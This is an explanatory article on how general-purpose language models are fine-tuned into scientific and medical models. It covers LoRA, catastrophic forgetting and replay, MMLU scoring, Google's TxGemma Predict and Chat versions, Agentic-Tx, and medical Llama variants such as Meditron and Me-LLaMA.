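# Scientific AI models built by fine-tuning general-purpose language models

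## How a general language model becomes a scientific one

Many AI models used in drug discovery, medicine, chemistry and biology began as general language models. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large and varied body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. A developer turns a general model into a scientific one by training it further on a smaller, selected set of data, such as molecules or medical exam questions. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is called the base model.

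Fine-tuning can produce a model that is hard to classify as either narrow (limited to one field) or general-purpose (trained on broad data and able to do many unrelated tasks). Google's TxGemma is a family of free-to-download models for drug discovery that predict such things as whether a molecule is toxic. *TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest conversational version answered 73.87% of questions correctly on a general exam of 57 subjects, including law and history. Its base model scored 75.38% before any drug-discovery training. The fine-tuned model is intended for pharmacologists but did almost as well on the exam as its general-purpose base, so whether it counts as narrow depends on whether the word refers to its purpose or its abilities.

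### What training changes

A language model consists mostly of its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that determine how the program turns an input into an output. The largest TxGemma model has 27 billion of them. The model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, starts with random weights. The training program runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, since all of these help with the prediction.

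This procedure does not sort the weights by subject, so a developer who needs only biochemistry cannot simply delete what the model learned about contract law. Developers instead train the model further, in one or more of three ways.

In continued pretraining, a general language model goes on predicting tokens, but in a large amount of raw text from one field. In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on one pass through 2.68 million biomedical papers. They then trained it on labelled examples to recognise how a chemical and a protein are related. It scored 84.2 out of 100 on that task, compared with 81.9 for a copy without the extra pretraining. The choice of text mattered, since a copy trained on Amazon reviews instead scored 79.4, lower than the copy without extra pretraining.

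Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and good answers. Without it, a pretrained model continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as plain-language requests and trained a model of 137 billion parameters on them, each time holding back a whole type of task for testing. Tuning improved the model's performance on most of the held-back tasks, so it had learned something about following requests in general. Models of 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at the held-back tasks. Wei and colleagues suspect that the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity, which is relevant here because many scientific models are about that size. In drug discovery, a typical request contains a molecule in SMILES notation, which spells out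 atoms and bonds in ordinary characters, and a question with a single-letter answer, such as whether the molecule can pass from the blood into the brain.

Reinforcement learning can train a model on problems with checkable answers, even without worked solutions. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The method suits any science where a computer can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Tulu 3 training run as small, with about 10,000 prompts, and as a precursor of today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

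All three can rewrite every weight, which leaves the developer with a second model as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap variant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the weights of the base model and trained a small add-on, an adapter, beside them. Take one of the large tables of weights inside the model, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

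W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is tiny. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, d can be as high as 12,288. A square table of that size holds 151 million weights, while A and B with r = 4 hold 98,304 between them. Across all of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

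A LoRA adapter can store only a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction sets but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. For reinforcement learning, a rank-1 adapter was enough, because this kind of training provides so little information. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model of 8 billion parameters has 3 million parameters. A model can therefore become much better at a science while taking in very little new information.

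Any narrowing caused by LoRA fine-tuning is reversible. Training leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged, so anyone who has the adapter can subtract its update BA from the fine-tuned weights and recover the base model with all its abilities.

### Why developers start from a general model

Cost is the obvious reason, and a rule of thumb puts a number on it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation; the total used in training measures its scale. By the count of Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to shift the weights afterwards takes about twice as many again, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Two plus four makes six:

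training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter TxGemma, the largest version, on 67 billion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. This estimate assumes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which is somewhat too high for LoRA because the frozen weights need no updates. Hu and colleagues saved about a quarter of the training time by using LoRA. Some laws classify AI models by the total FLOP used in training.

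The model is the same size in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the compute each takes is proportional to the number of tokens processed. In DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), pretraining used 200 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of chemistry stopped helping after about five passes, or 1.5 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the pretraining total.

Scientific data are also scarce. One of the datasets used to train TxGemma, which labels molecules by whether they cause cancer, has 196 training examples. That is far too few to train a large network from random weights, but may be enough to fine-tune one that has already learned some chemistry. According to Google's *TxGemma* page for developers, fine-tuning TxGemma in turn takes less data and computing than training without a pretrained model.

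Fine-tuning alone is not always the most efficient method. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* describes mixing the scientific data into pretraining from the start, repeating them many times, and then fine-tuning on them. For chemistry, this reached the same result with 1.4 times fewer pretraining tokens, and the model lost less of its general knowledge during fine-tuning. For mathematical proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model made this way beat a conventional 3-billion-parameter one. In chemistry, it closed only 23% of the gap between conventional models of those sizes, which the DatologyAI team attributes to chemistry text being closer to ordinary web text. Only developers who can pay for pretraining can use this method, and most makers of scientific models download a base model that is already pretrained.

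A chemist can type a request to a fine-tuned language model, add a description of the disease, and ask a follow-up question because the base model had already learned English. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is a specialist model, built for one scientific task with no general language model underneath. It never had the ability to answer questions about other subjects, such as contract law, so further training could not restore that ability.

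### Forgetting and replay

Training a general model on chemistry alone can make it worse at history, because the same weights serve both subjects and the training doesn't penalize wrong answers about history. A drop in performance on earlier tasks, whatever its cause, is called forgetting, or often "catastrophic forgetting" in the literature. How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions, either by having it imitate given answers or by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, and repeated this with dozens of settings. As chemistry scores improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but dropped with imitation, and the drop was fast as the chemistry score approached its best.

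What predicted the loss was the distance between the fine-tuned model and its base, measured on the new task alone:

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the base model and the fine-tuned model give to possible answers, KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over questions from the new task. The relation accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images, and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning keeps this difference small because it trains on answers that the model itself produced, so it mostly makes some of the existing answers more likely. Imitation can shift the model toward answers it would hardly ever have given. Two developers could therefore train the same base model to the same chemistry score and end up with models that differ greatly in how much general ability they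 retain.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing general data into the domain training. Research reviewed in *Reading the News* (2026) shows that as little as 1% of earlier material can reduce forgetting. The base model's original data are often secret, in which case developers substitute similar public text. Abilities fade at different rates and at different points in training, so a fixed share of general data is imprecise. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the mixture during training, adding general data where the model's performance is measurably declining.

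Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying general data during fine-tuning can improve performance on the new task. In small models, replay helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data. It also raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. The benefit was greatest when the target field was rare in pretraining, as much scientific data is. So even a developer who cares only about chemistry may have good reason to preserve a model's general ability.

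### MMLU and its floor

The test used on TxGemma is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the most common check on what a model retains after fine-tuning. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One law question is about whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a warning sign and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at about 90%, while untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%. The test is still in use, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses the answers of 4,272 models to it.

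Raw scores understate losses because a model can score 25% by guessing. A model that falls from 75% to 50% has lost a third of its score but half of its margin over guessing. A fairer measure is the share of that margin the model keeps, (score after − 25) / (score before − 25). By this measure, the conversational TxGemma kept 97% of its base model's margin.

Two features of the test limit what any such score can show. The score is an average across subjects, so a gain in college chemistry can hide a loss in law. The marking also usually takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write a sentence and can score well even if it is useless in conversation. If training leaves a model answering "A" to every question, it will score about 25%, no matter how much knowledge of law its weights still encode.

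### Three senses of narrow

A model may be narrow in purpose, meaning that its developer built it for one field and says so. This is the easiest kind of narrowness to establish, because it only requires checking the licence or documentation, but it is not evidence of what the model can do.

A fine-tuned model may be narrow in observed behaviour, meaning that it does badly outside its field when tested as it stands. The general ability it still shows is called its retained ability. Measuring this requires tests outside the model's field, so a developer who runs only chemistry benchmarks on a chemistry model will have no evidence of whether it is narrow in this sense.

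A fine-tuned model may also be narrow in recoverable ability, the strictest sense. Recoverable abilities no longer show, but return after a little further training or a change of prompt. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found such abilities in small experimental models. Testing for them requires trying to bring them back, and a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. With LoRA, anyone who has the adapter can restore all the original model's abilities by removing it.

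AlphaFold is narrow in all three senses. A fine-tuned language model can be narrow in some senses but not others. To tell which, one has to know the base model, the training the developer added, and which general abilities were and were not measured afterwards.

The choice of sense matters for proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people across most fields. These proposals would often exempt scientific and medical AI, so somebody will have to decide which models qualify. If a declared purpose is enough, a developer could get an exemption for a very capable general model by training it on some biology and renaming it. If the model must have no recoverable general ability, the ban could cover tools that hospitals and laboratories already use.

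## TxGemma: one base model, two degrees of specialisation

Google DeepMind made two versions of TxGemma, Predict and Chat, from the same base model and gave both the same amount of further training. It trained Predict only on drug-development data and Chat mostly on general requests and answers. Comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on how the choice of training data affects a scientific model's general ability. The two versions scored 20 points apart on MMLU, a general exam.

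### From Tx-LLM to TxGemma

Zambrano Chaves, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an earlier Google model, *Tx-LLM*, by fine-tuning PaLM-2, a general-purpose language model, on 66 drug-development prediction tasks. The tasks came from the Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of datasets that runs from the search for disease genes to the outcomes of clinical trials. Most of the leading models for these tasks are specialists built for a single task, whereas Tx-LLM handled all 66 with one set of weights. It beat the best specialist on 22 tasks and came within 10% on another 21.

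Training on a mixture of tasks helped. A smaller version of Tx-LLM did better on 43 of 56 small-molecule datasets when it was trained on all the data, including proteins and nucleic acids, than when it was trained on small molecules alone. But Tx-LLM could only make predictions, because Zambrano Chaves and colleagues had not trained it to follow ordinary language. It could not explain to a chemist why a molecule looked toxic.

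According to *Introducing TxGemma* (Azizi, 2025), Google built TxGemma as an open successor to Tx-LLM after many people asked to use and fine-tune the earlier model. TxGemma is based on Gemma 2, a family of general-purpose models that anyone can download. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) states that the largest of these was trained on 13 trillion tokens, mostly English, from web pages, code and scientific articles. The Predict version of TxGemma comes in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the Chat version comes in the two larger sizes. The scores below are for the 27-billion-parameter models unless another size is given.

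### One prompt, step by step

Wang and colleagues turned the data into 7,080,338 training prompts, all built in the same way. Of these, 1,421 concern the blood-brain barrier, the layer that keeps most foreign drugs out of the brain. Google's documentation for developers includes a complete example. It opens with a one-line instruction to answer a question about drug properties. Two sentences of background explain what the barrier is and why it matters for drugs that act on the nervous system. The question asks whether a given molecule (A) does not cross the barrier or (B) crosses it. Last comes the molecule, in SMILES notation:

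`CN1C(=O)CN=C(C2=CCCCC2)c2cc(Cl)ccc21`

The letters stand for atoms (Cl is chlorine), the equals signs mark double bonds, and a repeated digit marks two atoms that join to close a ring. This string represents tetrazepam, a muscle relaxant closely related to diazepam (Valium). Tetrazepam crosses the barrier, so the right answer is "(B)".

When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues removed the background sentences from Tx-LLM's prompts, scores fell on 49 of the 66 tasks. For example, ToxCast, a large toxicity collection, contains the same molecules many times, with different labels for different laboratory tests. Without the background sentences, the prompt doesn't specify which test the question is about.

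Some tasks require a number, which the model gives as an integer from 0 to 1,000. One requires the starting materials of a chemical reaction, written in SMILES. But more than half of the prompts, about 3.7 million, are two-way questions like the one above, always answered "(A)" or "(B)". This matters when interpreting the general exam, whose questions have four options.

For the drug-development tests, Wang and colleagues put ten solved examples before each question, using the known molecules most similar to the one in the question. In their sample prompt for tetrazepam, all ten example molecules cross the blood-brain barrier, so the model could answer correctly by copying their answer. Copying probably does not explain the scores in general, because Tx-LLM, which had nearly the same training data, did about equally well with and without solved examples.

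### Two mixtures of training data

Training made 12 passes over Predict's prompts, for a total of 67 billion tokens. Each dataset contributed in proportion to its size, so two large screening collections supplied 35% of the prompts and blood-brain barrier data supplied 0.02%.

Chat trained on the same number of tokens, but only 30% of its data came from drug development. The other 70% was general requests and answers of the kind Google used to turn Gemma 2 into a chat assistant. Mixing in general data like this is a form of replay, and as little as 1% can reduce forgetting.

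If the 30% refers to tokens, Chat processed about 20 billion tokens of drug-development data, or between three and four passes, compared with 12 for Predict. Chat therefore had more general training and less scientific training than Predict. When it does worse on a scientific task, either difference could be the reason. Wang and colleagues report only these two mixtures, so their results don't show whether 10% general data would have protected the model as well as 70% did.

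### What the models gained in drug development

Before fine-tuning, Gemma 2 was close to useless on many of these tasks. One example is predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier. Yes-or-no tasks like this are usually scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen molecule that crosses above a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemma 2 scored 0.546 and Predict scored 0.907. The best specialist model scored 0.915, which is within Predict's margin of error.

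Wang and colleagues report that Predict beat the best specialist on 26 of the 66 tasks, and either beat it or came within 10% on 50. In their score tables, however, Predict is ahead on only 22 tasks, and the total reaches 26 only if one tie and three tasks with no listed specialist score count as wins. Predict also beat its predecessor Tx-LLM on 45 tasks, and on two of five shared tasks it clearly beat LlaSMol, a language model fine-tuned for chemistry alone.

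Predict did best on questions that combine a molecule with words, such as the name of a disease or a description of a cancer cell line. It beat the specialists at predicting clinical trial outcomes in all three phases, though by small margins (0.739 against 0.723 in phase 3). Tx-LLM had shown the same pattern. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues suggest that the base model had learned about diseases and cell lines in pretraining, whereas the specialist for clinical trials represents a disease only as a point in a network. If so, general knowledge contributes directly to the scientific result, and a developer who removed it could make the model worse at its scientific task.

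On purely chemical tasks, specialist models often still did better than Predict. In retrosynthesis, or working out the starting materials for a desired molecule, Predict gave the right set 8.4% of the time, compared with 41.5% for a specialist. The smallest version of Predict, with 2 billion parameters, scored 28.7%, so size alone doesn't explain the low score.

Chat's broader training lowered its median score across the tasks to 10.69% below Predict's, with the largest losses on tasks that require a numerical answer. Its median was still 29.67% above the base model's. On the blood-brain barrier task, Chat scored 0.861. The smallest Predict model, less than a tenth the size, scored 0.864, so it would do as well for screening large numbers of molecules on this task.

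In return, Chat can discuss its predictions. Wang and colleagues asked it to explain why a certain molecule should cross the barrier, and it gave a fluent answer about fat solubility, molecular weight and hydrogen bonds. One reason it gave was that the molecule has a long alkyl chain (a string of carbon atoms), but the longest run of carbons outside the rings in the SMILES string is only three atoms. Wang and colleagues warn that these explanations reflect correlations and may not give the real cause.

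TxGemma can also serve as a base model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both Predict and Gemma 2 to forecast serious side effects in clinical trials, using up to 14,368 trials. When the models saw only the drug's structure, Predict needed less than 10% of the data to match Gemma 2. When the prompts also described the trial in English, which Gemma 2 could already read, both models improved and Predict's knowledge of chemistry gave it less of an advantage.

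All of these results come from existing datasets, and Wang and colleagues had not yet checked any prediction in a laboratory. They did demonstrate Predict on a small search for an ovarian cancer drug. From three genes it picked PIK3CA, which is known to mutate in that cancer. From three molecules it picked alpelisib, an approved breast cancer drug that was not in its training data. It estimated that 30 nanomolar of alpelisib would block half of the target's activity, while the experimental value is about 5 nanomolar. The test was easy because each shortlist had only three candidates, and one of the molecules was randomly generated.

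### What general ability remained

Wang and colleagues report TxGemma's scores on only one general benchmark, MMLU. They gave the model no solved examples and took the option to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer. The table shows the results alongside the blood-brain barrier scores.

| | Gemma 2 (base) | Predict | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning data | none | drug development only | 30% drug development, 70% general |
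| Blood-brain barrier (AUROC, guessing = 0.5) | 0.546 | 0.907 | 0.861 |
| MMLU (guessing = 25%) | 75.38% | 53.60% | 73.87% |
| Share of the base's margin over guessing | 100% | 57% | 97% |

The last row corrects for guessing. For Predict the calculation is

(53.60 − 25) / (75.38 − 25) = 0.57

Chat's loss of 1.5 points is small. The test's exact wording and layout can move a score by nearly that much. *Gemma 2* reports a standard deviation of 1.0 point for the same base model across 12 ways of running MMLU. In a few subjects, including medical genetics and college chemistry, Chat did slightly better than its base. Google gives Chat a narrow intended use, the research and development of therapeutics, but by this measure it behaves like a general-purpose model that has also learned drug development.

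Predict's loss of 21.8 points, or about 3,070 of the exam's 14,079 questions, is far too large to be noise. Even so, Predict still showed a good deal of general ability after twelve passes through nothing but drug-development prompts. It scored well above guessing, and above the 34.5% that untrained people scored when the exam was new. Its result is close to the 52.2% that the smallest Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, scored when given five solved examples.

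### Lost knowledge or a changed answer format

Wang and colleagues conclude from the exam that training only on therapeutic data can diminish the general knowledge a model acquired in pretraining. The scores are consistent with that but do not establish it, because the training could also have changed how Predict answers multiple-choice questions. It had seen millions of questions whose answer was "(A)" or "(B)" and none whose answer was "(C)" or "(D)", so it may favour the first two letters whatever the question is about.

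If the right answers are spread about evenly across the four letters, a model that never chose C or D could score at most about 50%. Predict scored 53.60%, so it must have chosen C or D correctly on some questions. But a partial bias towards A and B could still account for the whole drop. If Predict had retained all of Gemma 2's knowledge, but switched to A or B on 58% of the questions that Gemma 2 had correctly answered C or D, it would score about 53.6%.

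That calculation only shows what is possible, and the real cause may well be a mixture of bias and loss. Counting how often Predict chose each letter would largely settle the question, but Wang and colleagues break the scores down only by subject. Another check would be to ignore the letters and compare the probabilities of the full written answers.

Two conversations with Predict suggest a problem of format. In the first, Wang and colleagues asked it in plain words about the blood-brain barrier. Although it had never been trained on open questions like this, it gave a coherent account of the cells, transport mechanisms and diseases involved. The topic was familiar, however, because the training prompts describe the barrier. The answer shows that Predict could still write connected prose, but it is no evidence about the model's knowledge of law or history.

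The second conversation began with a prompt in the standard form, which Predict answered with "(B)". When asked which properties help a drug to cross, and told not to answer with a letter, it gave one sensible sentence about small size and fat solubility. When asked, with the same instruction, whether the drug in question had those properties, it replied "(B)". It had reverted to the answer format it had produced millions of times in training. Ignorance of chemistry is an unlikely explanation, because it had just named the relevant properties.

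Wang and colleagues suspect that Predict cannot explain its predictions because of "catastrophic forgetting". Their experience with Chat suggests some caution, because a model that fails to do something in conversation may still be able to do it. When they asked Chat to justify a forecast about a clinical trial, it refused and referred them to other sources. When they rewrote the prompt so that the reasoning came before the answer, Chat gave five steps of reasoning.

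On this evidence, Predict's observed behaviour is partly narrow. Nobody has reported trying to restore its general ability, for instance with a short round of general fine-tuning, so how much could be recovered is unknown. Google's documentation says Predict "expects a narrow form of prompting", which is a fair summary of the conversations but describes the model's input, not how much knowledge the model has.

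*Gemma 2* reports the base model's results on 17 general benchmarks, including 74.0% on school mathematics problems and 51.8% on short programming tasks. Wang and colleagues repeated only one of these, MMLU, and only for the largest versions. No published score shows whether Predict can still program.

The downloadable models differ slightly from the main ones in the paper. Google trained the released versions only on datasets whose licences allow commercial use. Their score tables cover 60 tasks, and the six missing ones include the three on clinical trials, where the original Predict had beaten the specialists. On the blood-brain barrier task, the released Predict scores 0.899, almost the same as the original. Wang and colleagues give no separate MMLU scores for the released versions.

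### Half a percent of the computing

The rule of six operations per parameter per token, which puts TxGemma's fine-tuning at about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, also gives an estimate for its base. Gemma 2 has 27.2 billion parameters, including those that represent its vocabulary. Pretraining on 13 trillion tokens therefore took about

6 × 27.2 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning added half a percent to that. Google pretrained the base model on 6,144 chips and fine-tuned it on only 256, which were of an older generation.

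Drug-development data is therefore a very small part of what TxGemma has processed, even for Predict, which was fine-tuned on nothing else. Predict and Chat were fine-tuned on the same number of tokens, so their estimated fine-tuning compute is identical, and a legal threshold based on training FLOP would treat them the same. Yet Predict kept 57% of its base model's margin over guessing, while Chat kept 97%.

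### Agentic-Tx: a general model with TxGemma as a tool

Wang and colleagues also built Agentic-Tx, in which Google's general-purpose model Gemini does the planning and calls TxGemma for specific predictions. Agentic-Tx first ran on Gemini 2.0 Pro and later on Gemini 2.5. Gemini writes down what information it needs, chooses a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it can answer. Agentic-Tx has 18 tools. Five use Predict, for example to estimate toxicity or the outcome of a phase 1 trial, and one passes questions to Chat. The others search PubMed, Wikipedia and the web, or look up molecules, genes and proteins in databases.

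In one published example, Agentic-Tx was asked which of two molecules was the better drug candidate. It looked up both in a chemical database and noted that the second was less fat-soluble, which often helps a drug to be absorbed. It then had Predict assess the second molecule, and recommended that molecule after Predict classified it as non-toxic. It never ran the same check on the first molecule, so the toxicity result could not favour either one. The specialised model did its part correctly, but the general model's plan was weak.

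Agentic-Tx did better than Gemini alone on all four sets of chemistry and biology questions that Wang and colleagues tried, but its lead was small with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 81.7% on 47 hard chemistry questions, compared with 79.5% for Gemini alone, a difference of one question. On 1,001 choices between candidate molecules, it scored 66.2% against 65.5%. Agentic-Tx's tools had helped the older Gemini 1.5 Pro much more on that second test, raising its score from 55.6% to 65.0%.

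It is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from TxGemma, because the system was tested only with all 18 tools or with none. The system often used toxicity prediction when choosing between candidate molecules. On the broader biology and chemistry questions, it relied mostly on PubMed and Wikipedia.

Agentic-Tx shows why an assessment of narrowness should specify whether it covers the fine-tuned model or the whole system. Predict's trouble with conversation does not matter here, because the software always sends it a prompt in the form it expects and Gemini handles the conversation. Tested alone, Predict would show reduced general ability, but the same weights also work inside a system that has all of Gemini's general ability and can search the web and plan several steps ahead. A rule applied only to the fine-tuned model would not account for these abilities, while one applied to the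 whole system would put Predict in the same class as Gemini, although Predict contributes only a letter or a number.

### Later models

Google does not appear to have replaced TxGemma. The company's list of health-related AI releases, which runs to April 2026, includes no second version, although Google has updated MedGemma, its medical model, more than once. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reported the latest version, MedGemma 2, on 4 December 2026.

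Azizi and Barral (2026) introduced the closest related model three days earlier, in *CellGemma*. It predicts how human cells respond to candidate treatments, to help researchers decide which cancer therapies to pursue. Azizi and Barral had both worked on TxGemma, and CellGemma covers one part of TxGemma's range, the response of cells to drugs. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* that it is built on a newer base model, Gemma 4.

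## Medical versions of Llama and Gemma

In 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of general-purpose language models whose weights researchers could download. Medical researchers soon began training it further on journal articles and exam questions. Since then, they have usually made a medical version of each stronger open model.

It is less clear how much fine-tuning improved these models than it is for TxGemma. Gemma 2 could barely predict whether a molecule enters the brain until Google trained it on such molecules, but Llama models could already answer many medical exam questions before any medical training. If the medical versions are little better than their base models, "medical" describes their intended use more than their abilities.

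### From PMC-LLaMA to Me-LLaMA

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built *PMC-LLaMA*, one of the first medical versions of Llama, from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They collected 4.8 million biomedical papers (75 billion tokens) and 30,000 medical textbooks (4 billion tokens). They thought the textbooks were more useful for teaching fundamentals, so each training batch contained 15 parts textbooks, 4 parts papers and 1 part general text. They included the general text to limit how much the model forgot from its earlier training.

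Continued pretraining ended after five passes through the textbooks, or about 20 billion tokens. By the same ratio, the model also trained on about 5 billion tokens of papers and 1.3 billion of general text. The full collection held 79 billion tokens, but training left out more than nine-tenths of the text from papers.

Wu and colleagues then instruction-tuned the model on 202 million tokens of medical consultations, exam questions with explanations, and facts from a medical database. They tested it on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 45.5% after training on exam questions. Continued pretraining raised this to 48.2%, and instruction tuning raised it to 56.4%. The largest single step, 5 points, came from adding patient-doctor conversations to the instruction data.

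The PMC-LLaMA paper used three test sets, all medical, so it did not measure what the model had forgotten. It did report that the model was weaker in free conversation, especially outside medicine. When a patient described a minor problem under the tongue, ChatGPT advised watching it, while PMC-LLaMA suggested a rather severe disease.

Meditron, released later in 2023, was built by continued pretraining of a much larger base model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Chen, Hernández Cano and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, assembled 48.1 billion tokens, nearly all from biomedical papers and abstracts. The data also included 46,469 clinical guidelines (official recommendations for treating patients) from bodies such as the World Health Organization. About 1% of the mixture, 420 million tokens, was general text. At the reported speed, one pass through the data took about two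 weeks on 128 chips.

Even this small amount of replay seems to have improved medical performance. In trials with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding 400 million general tokens to the papers raised the average medical score from 54.6% to 56.2%. Kotha and Liang later found a similar benefit in other subjects.

The finished 70-billion-parameter model averaged 63.3% on five medical tests, compared with 60.8% for its base. More than half of that gain came from PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts. The base model's PubMedQA score varied by 7.3 points either way, depending on which solved examples the prompt contained. The 7-billion-parameter base's score varied by 51 points. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from the prompt.

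Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Me-LLaMA*, continued pretraining the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 129 billion tokens of biomedical papers, hospital notes and general text, in a 15:1:4 ratio. General text therefore made up about 26 billion tokens, or 20% of the total, some 60 times as much as in Meditron. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the larger model's continued pretraining took about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, five times as much as TxGemma's fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues then made chat versions with LoRA and 214,595 instructions. Removing the LoRA adapter would restore Me-LLaMA as it was after continued pretraining, but not the original Llama 2.

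### General knowledge before and after

Xie and colleagues also tested all three families and their base models on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. The last column corrects for guessing, as was done for TxGemma.

| Medical model | General text in continued pretraining | Base model's MMLU | Medical model's MMLU | Share of the base's margin over guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 5% | 50.1% | 47.4% | 89% |
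| Meditron 7B | 1% | 54.0% | 52.8% | 96% |
| Meditron 70B | 1% | 69.2% | 67.8% | 97% |
| Me-LLaMA 13B | 20% | 57.0% | 58.0% | 103% |
| Me-LLaMA 70B | 20% | 69.2% | 71.2% | 105% |

They also report a 3-point drop for the 13-billion-parameter PMC-LLaMA, but they measured it against Llama 2, and Wu and colleagues built PMC-LLaMA on the first LLaMA.

None of these models is narrow in observed behaviour by this measure. The biggest loss among them is far smaller than that of TxGemma's Predict version, which kept 57% of its base model's margin. One likely reason is that these models trained on medical papers, which are ordinary prose, whereas Predict trained on millions of prompts whose answer was often a single letter.

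Xie and colleagues credit Me-LLaMA's result to its larger share of general text. The table doesn't establish this, since PMC-LLaMA also had a larger share than Meditron and still lost more. The training runs differed in other ways too, including the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Me-LLaMA's was nearly 19 times lower than the large Meditron's, and smaller steps alone could have reduced forgetting.

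*BioMamba* is a better test of replay, although its models are small and do not come from the Llama family. At 370 million parameters, a model trained only on PubMed text was 69% worse at predicting Wikipedia text than one whose training mixture was 80% PubMed. Here too, general data did not hurt performance on medical text, since the PubMed-only model was also about 6% worse at predicting PubMed text.

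The MMLU scores may understate how much general ability the models lost. Xie and colleagues list 20,000 training questions for MMLU, and in the same comparison, the MedQA results for Me-LLaMA and Llama 2 come from models already trained on MedQA's practice questions. The models had probably trained on general exam questions too before being tested on MMLU. If so, the scores include some ability that this training restored, and the models might have shown larger losses without it. Also, about 13% of MMLU's questions are on medicine or biology, so gains there could offset losses elsewhere.

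### Medical models against their own bases

Me-LLaMA's measured gain over Llama 2 depended strongly on how the models were tested. Without solved examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.5% on MedQA and Me-LLaMA scored 28.1%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain Llama 2's score. Xie and colleagues read the answers of the 13-billion-parameter models, which had scored zero, and found that the scoring program had failed to recognise what the models wrote. After both larger models were trained on MedQA questions, Llama 2 scored 59.8% and Me-LLaMA 62.3%, so most of the earlier gain had come from giving answers in a form the program could read.

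In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) sought to remove such effects by comparing each of seven medical language models, including both sizes of Meditron, with the exact base model it was built from. Such comparisons were not standard practice. OpenBioLLM, Clinical-Camel and BioMedGPT-LM had all been released without one, and none of the developers had tested whether their gains could be due to chance.

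Jeong and colleagues chose a separate prompt for each model. They generated ten prompt formats at random, added a standard one, and combined these with ten sets of three solved examples, for 110 combinations. They tested the combinations on up to 500 practice questions and kept the one that worked best for each model. If a medical model's developers recommended a format, Jeong and colleagues used it and varied only the examples. The prompt that suits a medical model often doesn't suit its base, so using the same prompt for both can create an apparent gain or hide a real one.

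They then ran both models on the test questions and redrew the set of questions at random 10,000 times to see how much the difference in accuracy varied. They counted a win for the medical model only if the 95% range of differences was entirely above zero, and a tie if the range included zero.

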